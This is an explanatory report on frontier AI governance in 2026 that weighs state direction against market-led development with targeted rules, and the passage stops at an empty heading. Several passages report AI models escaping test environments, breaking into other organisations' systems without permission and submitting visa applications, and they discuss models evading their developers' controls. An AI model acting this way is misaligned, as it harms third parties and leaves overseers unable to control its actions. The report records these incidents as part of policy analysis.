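# Should government direct frontier AI development, or should markets lead under targeted rules?

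## What state direction and targeted rules mean, and who governs frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them. In the United States, those companies are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China also has private laboratories. The companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Governments disagree about how much of that to leave to them, and the issue has reached voters. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll from the November 2026 US midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

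Some of the pressure comes from accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models escaped a test environment onto the internet and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. Some also comes from the state's own demand for the technology. Early in 2026 the US Department of War quarrelled with Anthropic, which was willing to support lawful national-security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that quarrel as the point when people outside specialist circles began asking under what circumstances a government would decide that a laboratory is too important to stay in private hands.

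People who want more public control ask for state direction, in which the government decides who may develop frontier AI, how fast, for what purpose or on what release terms. People who want companies and competition to lead can still accept targeted rules, which impose legal duties (such as disclosure, incident reports, audits and liability) for defined harms or developers but let companies decide what to build.

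### The ladder of options

At least eight positions lie between leaving frontier AI companies alone and owning them, and governments and legislators have tried or proposed something close to each.

The lowest level of government involvement is having no AI-specific law. General law still applies, so a company that defrauds its customers or breaks a contract is liable like any other. The White House's 2026 legislative framework comes close to this level. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary not yet checked by an editor, describes a proposal to override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies.

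The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, is an example of targeted rules. It would make developers report AI incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is narrower and would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking.

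The next level up is voluntary pre-release review, in which government testers see a model before the public does if the developer agrees. A June 2026 executive order set up a 30-day window for this review. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model until an agency approves it, so the agency can block a model simply by not acting. The United States has no such system for AI models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would initially be even stricter. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to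 protect the public.

A government can also issue discretionary orders case by case instead of setting a standing requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, combines both approaches. It would impose reporting duties and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or even internal use on finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The US government has already acted by discretionary order without such a statute, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

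Equity stakes make the state a part owner of a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites the American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, reported talks about a 5% public stake in OpenAI, and reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has benefited from public support.

For AI, the two highest rungs exist only in proposals. One is a single state project, in which the government funds and runs its own effort, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme on that model. The other is full ownership of the existing companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence,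 which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning, not immediate policy.

The phrase "government or market" suggests a single dial. In fact two separate decisions are at stake, and the options distribute them differently.

| Option | Who chooses what gets built | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific law | The company | The company; courts, under general law |
| Targeted rules | The company | The company; courts and agencies can penalise a breach |
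| Voluntary pre-release review | The company | The company, once it has heard from the testers |
| Licensing | The company, within what the agency will approve | The agency |
| Discretionary orders | The company | The official who holds the power |
| Equity stake | The company, unless the state has votes and uses them | The company, with the same proviso |
| Single state project | The government, for its own project | The government, for its own project |
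| Full ownership | The government | The government |

Regulating an industry's safety is different from directing its output. A health inspector can close a restaurant's kitchen but does not write the menu. Similarly, an aviation regulator certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly, while manufacturers decide which aircraft to design and airlines decide where to fly them. The American government directed output in 1942, when it ordered carmakers to stop producing civilian cars so that their factories could make military equipment.

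Because the two decisions are separate, a step on the ladder that looks like a bigger intrusion can give the state less power to stop a model. Equity stakes sound more intrusive than licensing, but Kalash wants any public stake to sit in a separate fund, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over what models produce. A state with only shares of that kind could not halt a dangerous release, while a state with only a licensing agency could. Someone whose main fear is catastrophe should therefore care most about who may stop a model, and can consistently want the government to hold only that power. Someone who wants AI to serve unprofitable public purposes, such as work on a neglected disease, needs the government to have some say in what gets built, which safety inspection does not provide.

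An agency that can refuse a release will also influence what companies think is worth building, so this report counts licensing and discretionary orders as state direction even though companies still draw up the plans. Private firms can also be able to block a release. Developers rent much of their computing power from a few cloud providers, and the Cairo Review suggests that effective control over releases may end up divided among laboratories, cloud providers and governments.

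Governments can also move from one rung to another. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely American path starts with visibility (reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters), moves to conditional permission for some training runs and deployments, and then to classified development and dependence on defence contracts. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government, or after a crisis. This growth of state influence without a takeover is usually called soft nationalization. Kalash argues that nationalization proper has already begun, since he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as forms of it. But that definition would also make many arms makers and farms partly nationalized, so calling a company nationalized would no longer indicate who makes its decisions.

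### Externalities, and rules before and after the fact

The usual economic reason for government to intervene in a market is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the market price therefore doesn't reflect. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, the owner and customers benefit, but the people upstairs lose sleep. Externalities can also be positive, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. When an AI model under test breaks into the systems of a firm that neither bought it nor agreed to the test, the harm to that firm is a negative externality.

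An externality is a reason to consider a rule, but it leaves open what kind. One of the main choices is whether the rule should apply before an activity (ex ante) or after it (ex post). In driving, for example, an ex ante rule requires people to pass a test before they drive alone, and an ex post rule requires a driver who hits a parked car to pay for the damage.

An ex ante rule delays harmless activity as well as harmful, and its writers have to know in advance what danger looks like. An ex post rule can draw on experience, but it only works if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, that party can afford to pay, and money can put the harm right, as it can for a dented door but not for a pandemic. Licensing is the clearest ex ante option on the ladder, and liability is the clearest ex post one. Incident reports fall in between, because a company files them after one failure in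 the hope of preventing the next.

### The United States in December 2026

American federal policy currently rests on a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.) The document runs to two pages. On 3 December officials met the companies again and attached dates to it, which CNA (2026) gives from a White House statement. The four commitments, with their deadlines, are these:

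- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems. The companies are to announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.
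- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. The deadline is 31 December 2026.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls from outside. The companies are to hire one by 31 December 2026.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the controls and receives the reports. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

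The accord's content is very close to a set of targeted rules, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have little to audit against except what the client has already written down. The public dates are still useful, because by February it should be possible to see which companies have hired an auditor. The signatories themselves accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

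The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, oversees all this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

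The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of that adoption, by around 12 February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability".

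The charter suggests that the report will not recommend giving government the lead role in managing risk. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry will remain the primary vehicle for that, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force is to suggest how the government can respond better to hacks and breaches under its existing authorities. Its work can run past 120 days or pass to a government agency, so a permanent body remains possible. The Force must keep America ahead as well as look for danger, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high".

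The Force's leaders take a firmer tone with the companies. Michael is building a system through which laboratories would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and in the week of the meeting the leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Yet the meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If a company reports late, the government will have to use an existing power or its influence as a customer.

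Congress could change that, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In November they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 senators to end debate. Trump can veto what Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On these figures, Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Any statute on frontier AI in the next two years therefore needs some Republican votes, and many if Trump objects.

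Some of those votes may exist. Obernolte is a Republican, his FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a version that would preempt only less strict state laws and widen incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. A stronger bill could please the new majority but lose the votes needed for an override.

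The majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Incoming chairs have promised many of both but have not agreed on who will run them. Some committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. State governments, some of which already have AI laws, may well act first.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

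Among Western governments, the European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on every developer of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers need no approval before releasing a model, so the Act is a system of targeted rules that also lets the Commission stop a model, mostly after release.

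Britain has no statute on frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models, some before release, with the developers' cooperation. It can publish its findings and share them with the developer, but it cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements, and the Cairo Review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies taking part.

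China's leading laboratories are mostly private or nearly so, and the state steers them without owning them. According to the Cairo Review, it does this through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory filing and registration of models, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance. Beijing could seize a laboratory more easily than Washington could, but it has less reason to, because it already has many other ways to get cooperation and a takeover might drive off engineers and slow the laboratory's work. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, and the Cairo Review expects Beijing to keep building controls around the AI companies instead of absorbing them.

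## The case for state direction

Western advocates of state direction range from the socialist magazine Jacobin to the chief executive of Anthropic. They want very different amounts of it, but their reasons have more in common. They argue that AI could do more damage than its makers can pay for, that a technology so close to a weapon belongs under public authority, that decisions affecting everyone need democratic consent, and that the public helped create the technology and should own part of it.

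### Four arguments for public control

Liability makes a company careful only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), so society would gain by spending anything up to that amount each year to remove the risk. But a company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year (0.001 × $50 billion), and other people bear the rest. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend at most $50 million a year to remove the risk, a twentieth of what removing it is worth to society.

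Suppose also that a monitoring system costs $200 million a year and would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million a year in expected damage but the company only $25 million, so a company that looked only at its own losses wouldn't build it. A bigger fine wouldn't help, because the disaster would already have bankrupted the company.

Legal economists call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof", a problem Steven Shavell set out in 1986. Suppose an AI company with $50 billion in assets could cause a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage. The damage is twenty times what the company could pay, so it might underspend on prevention by up to a factor of twenty. For a company with $500 billion, the factor would be at most two. Managers also care about their reputations and their own survival, which a pandemic would threaten too. Compulsory insurance could close the gap, as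 it does for drivers, but only if some insurer could pay out $1 trillion.

People who want more public control of AI often cite the scale of the harm it could cause. An essay carried by Portside argues that there is no limit to the harm runaway AI could do to food, water, finance and public health, and concludes that the United States should nationalize "key parts of AI". Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, calls for special duties for risks where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. The possible scale of the harm is a good reason to act before it happens, since afterwards there may be no one left to pay damages. But the government could do that through a safety rule enforced by inspectors, without taking ownership.

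In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, went further and called for parts of the AI industry to be nationalized. *Who should own AI?*, a reply in the Business Times, summarizes their comparison of AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear technology can power a city or destroy one, so states control it everywhere and have signed treaties to stop its spread. Advanced AI could also do useful work or help someone disable a power grid or design a lethal pathogen, so it may deserve similar treatment.

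OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, points out that the American government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires detailed knowledge of how the weapon works, which a government has good reason not to share with a software company.

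The Business Times replies that a state can contain uranium but not code, which has already spread through universities, open repositories and freely downloadable Chinese models. This is a strong objection to controlling models that are already public, but a weaker one to controlling a new frontier model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are still on its developer's servers, where guards and security rules can protect them. The Business Times accepts that the nuclear comparison has some force for the most capable models. But the comparison doesn't settle who should own them, since private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences.

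Senator Bernie Sanders makes the argument from consent. In a New York Times article quoted in Schneier's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, he asked whether "a handful of billionaires" should determine humanity's future with almost no democratic input. In its blueprint, OpenAI similarly wants democratic processes, rather than any one laboratory or company, to set the pace of AI innovation.

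Election results and polls support part of this argument. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring cite the combined share, 56%, for "AI and data centers", but if this is the same poll, the question was about data centers. People dislike data centers partly because of electricity prices and the environment, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community.

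CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. It also reports that more voters saw AI as a net harm to society than as a net benefit. These answers show that many voters were uneasy about AI, but neither question was about who should control frontier models. The ballot measures weren't about that either. Voters passed most of those that restricted data centers, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

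Other polls address the question more directly. In a February and March survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". The figure was 68% in June and July, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, according to the Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

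Many of the same people have little confidence in the government. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters were asked a month earlier who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A large majority wants more regulation, but these polls give no evidence that it wants licensing or public ownership. And if the argument is that everyone affected should have a say, an American election leaves out most of them, because they live in other countries.

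Some arguments for state direction appeal to fairness. According to The Business Times, Baig and Annett say the public should receive a dividend from AI profits because today's AI grew out of decades of publicly funded research and its training data came from all of us. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if technology executives are right that their products will destroy many people's livelihoods, they can't reasonably complain when the public takes part of their companies.

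This argument justifies a payment better than it justifies control. Public research also contributed to many drugs and the internet, and governments usually collect their return through taxes. The data came from people all over the world, so a fund that paid only Americans would compensate only a fraction of those who supplied it.

### Powers to block or license a release

The most developed proposals would keep the companies private but create a power to stop dangerous models. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that governments should ensure a model's release is "blocked or reversed" if it fails to meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for broader legal authority to block or deter deployment than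 current law or the bills then before Congress provided.

For example, the company's framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

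Under one option in the framework, an agency could step in if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator lacked independence, competence, time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, and that it should not act on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would leave the most important judgment to the evaluators, with officials enforcing it.

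In October 2026 Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If an AI agent were about to wipe the databases of 200 firms, costing each $3 million and injuring nobody, the government could not use this power because the damage would total only $600 million.

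Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the laboratories and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but could not shut it down itself. No other department, agency or officer could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

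Read literally, that last provision would make it much harder for officials to repeat a recent intervention without a judge. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of American export-control restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft would therefore give the government a new power but also take away some of the discretion it already uses.

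The damage threshold in Anthropic's draft is typical of US bills on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these bills generally define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same two figures as the draft. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without first persuading a judge.

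The draft also looks weaker than Anthropic's own framework in two places. The reported grounds for blocking a model don't include automated research. And the framework lists ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, such as pooled funding and random assignment. The draft, as Business Today reports it, lets a laboratory pay its evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, so an evaluator hoping for next year's contract would still have a reason to please the laboratory. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures.

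OpenAI's blueprint would require government testing of the most capable models before public release but leave the release decision to the developer. Congress would first make CAISI, the federal testing centre, permanent and give it funding and flexible hiring rules. The testing requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

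That makes the blueprint a set of targeted rules rather than state direction, which is awkward given what it says about pace. If a developer can always release over CAISI's objections, the developer still decides how fast to go. OpenAI partly answers this by describing CAISI's job as giving policymakers what they need to decide on pace, and by leaving room for the centre to take on responsibilities later. Congress would therefore have to pass another law before anyone could order a company to slow down.

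A licence modelled on drug approval would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it satisfies the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and works. An AI agency with similar powers could attach conditions to an approval or withdraw it later. The Business Times, which opposes nationalization for almost the whole industry, supports this kind of testing and certification for high-risk systems.

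The proposals differ most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, or when the agency is simply too busy to decide:

| Design | What it takes to keep a model from release | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer chooses to hold it back | The developer may release it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce persuades a federal judge that the danger is imminent | The developer may release it |
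| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release it |
| Drug-style licence | The agency withholds approval | The model stays unreleased |

Licensing suits someone who thinks a mistaken release could be irreversible and a mistaken delay would only waste time. But proving a model safe would be harder than proving a drug safe. A drug company tests a medicine at a stated dose on patients with a stated disease, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses, many of which its developer never thought of. Licensing only the release of models would also not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as Anthropic's models escaping their test environments. To prevent those, the government would have to license training or internal use as well.

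### A single national or allied project

Some advocates think no set of rules will be enough and that the government should build the most powerful systems itself, or at least run the effort. The best-known forecast of such an effort is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

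Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture or a set of defence contracts between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, rather than a military seizure of the laboratories. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and close allies would take part. The companies might continue to exist, much as Boeing does, while the national-security state set the direction. Officials would then have one set of model weights to guard and no domestic rivals to race, but there would be no rival laboratory to notice the project's mistakes.

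No such project exists as of December 2026, though the forecast's dates haven't passed. The government has intervened in other ways. It banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, restricted its models in June and signed the voluntary accord with the companies in September. The idea has also moved closer to ordinary politics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he had long thought AGI "might be better" as a government project, although he considered this unlikely on the current course, according to Futurism. Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, warned his fellow executives that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military, the government would nationalize its technology.

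Aschenbrenner wanted a single project so that the United States and its allies would develop advanced AI first, but such a project could also be used to prevent a race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The plan depends on China joining or at least stopping, because a moratorium that only Western countries observed would leave China free to continue.

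### Public stakes and nationalization

Sanders proposes to take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and put it in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) for the American people. The fund would receive half of any dividends the companies paid. If they paid $10 billion in a year, it would get $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. Each person's share would therefore be small unless AI profits became enormous, as many people building AI expect.

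If the government bought the shares at market value, the public would gain only if the stock later rose. To collect a return on past research and data, the public would have to get the shares for less than they are worth, at existing shareholders' expense.

A 50% stake could also give the state control, depending on the voting rights attached. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Even without votes, it would have a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

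Some of Bernie Sanders's allies think public ownership alone is not enough. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI company, and that workers whose jobs are at risk may be the largest stakeholders in the technology's future. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders agree with the senator that concentrated power is the most urgent danger, but have rejected his fund as the remedy. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. They point out that people who feared corporate control of AI founded both companies, and that market incentives then turned both into the kind of corporation their founders had worried about.

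That condition would make nationalization much cheaper. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so a takeover at the height of a boom could cost far more than one after a crash. But the state would then take over when the companies were failing rather than when their models were most dangerous, which could be too late for anyone worried about a weapons-grade model built during the boom.

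Calls for full nationalization usually cover only part of the AI industry. Baig and Annett called for nationalizing parts of it, and the Portside essay called for nationalizing key parts. The Business Times divides the industry into frontier models, the infrastructure of chips and data centers, and the thousands of companies that build applications. It argues that the safety argument for nationalization applies mainly to frontier models. A state that took over only the frontier laboratories would still have to buy chips and rent computing power from private suppliers, or build its own.

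Baig and Annett also compared AI with central banking, which suggests one way to run a nationalized laboratory. In most rich countries, elected politicians set the central bank's goals, and officials with fixed terms set interest rates independently. A public laboratory could have a similarly independent board, with a legal duty to put safety first and protection from dismissal over unpopular decisions. But the board would be harder to hold to account than a central bank, because much of the laboratory's work would be secret, whereas inflation figures are public.

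### Slowing AI down or winning a race

Supporters of state direction disagree most deeply about speed. McQue reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge in order to win, as did the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Voters are also split. The Los Angeles Times reports that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important, and that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so.

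Because of this split, the same prediction can count for state direction or against it. The Business Times warns that nationalized laboratories would probably develop AI more slowly and make it less capable, though perhaps safer. That outcome is much of the appeal for supporters who want a pause, but those who want to beat China have to show that a state project would move at least as fast as private companies.

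The two groups could still both support a bill that lets the executive branch approve or stop training runs. One group would expect it to refuse dangerous runs, and the other would expect it to put the best chips and researchers into a national effort. But they can't both get what they want from the bill, and the president will decide between them. Until January 2029 that is Trump, who has said repeatedly that he wants the United States to beat China and that regulation could slow it down. Sanders told McQue that Trump might still be persuaded on safety, because he "changes his mind every day".

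## The case for market-driven development with targeted rules

If the state directs AI development, much depends on who holds office. People who want markets to lead would leave most decisions about AI to companies, investors and customers. Government would enforce a short list of duties, though they disagree about how short the list should be.

### How much law the market side accepts

Adam Thierer makes the broadest case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a discovery process, in which companies try rival products, technologies and business models, and competition shows which ones work. One laboratory might build a few enormous models and another many small, cheap ones, without either having to persuade an official first. This view of markets goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek,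 who argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. If the state part-owned the companies, Thierer writes, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed.

Thierer argues that outright government ownership ("hard" nationalization) and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals ("soft" nationalization) rest on the same mistaken assumption, that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation". A Manhattan Project for AI plainly assumes this. It is less obvious that a public fund with non-voting shares does, since its supporters may be happy for markets to choose the products and want only some of the profits. But a government that owned part of one company would gain when that company beat its rivals, while also writing the rules for all of them. Thierer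 thinks broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations would address people's concerns better.

The discovery argument is stronger for deciding what to build than for deciding how safely to build it, because markets correct mistakes through losses to buyers and sellers. A company that makes a chatbot nobody wants loses money and stops. But if a company's model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will not be its customers, and a fall in sales would come too late to prevent the harm.

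Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants some laws specific to AI. He wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* after Anthropic held back Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities the company considered too dangerous for general release. Ball credits light regulation for American success in computers and the internet, and thinks it should remain the starting point for AI. But he thinks AI is different enough that a fully hands-off approach is unlikely to work.

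Ball's case against a state project is mostly practical. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and he doubts that a Manhattan Project for AI could employ them. Taxpayers would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, on data centers, which many of them already dislike even when private companies pay. The staffing problem would be worst in a classified project. Licensing or a public shareholding wouldn't create it, because researchers would still work for private companies. The original Manhattan Project employed foreign scientists, including Enrico Fermi, so a government could choose looser rules if it accepted more risk to its secrets.

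Ball objects to licensing because frontier AI poses too wide a range of risks for one agency to master, and because both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. He would instead set a national standard for transparency about the most serious risks, fund CAISI to test models for national-security dangers, and build a network of private organisations to inspect the laboratories. His first objection is weaker against a licence that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the risks on which he himself wants disclosure.

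The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also published a case for a light-touch law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but the administration prefers a light touch and can veto it. He sees this as a chance to pass a modest law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

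A statute could also restrain the president. In their Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) object to the export-control orders that cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. They argue that an administration that keeps this power will ignore any new framework whenever it has other goals, so Congress should hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI law.

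Yet Beier and MacCarthy also want every frontier model to have a government licence, based on an independent audit. If the government didn't act on an audit within a set time, the audit would count as approved. The agency therefore couldn't hold up a model past the deadline, but it could presumably refuse the model before then. Although Beier and MacCarthy share Ball's dislike of arbitrary power, their proposal is state direction with a default in favour of release.

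The difference between almost no AI law and bounded duties matters most before anyone has been hurt. Suppose a laboratory's own tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. General law would punish the laboratory if it lied to investors about this, and victims could sue after an attack. But a targeted rule can require the laboratory to tell the government or the public what it found, which general law might not do.

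### What the three state laws require

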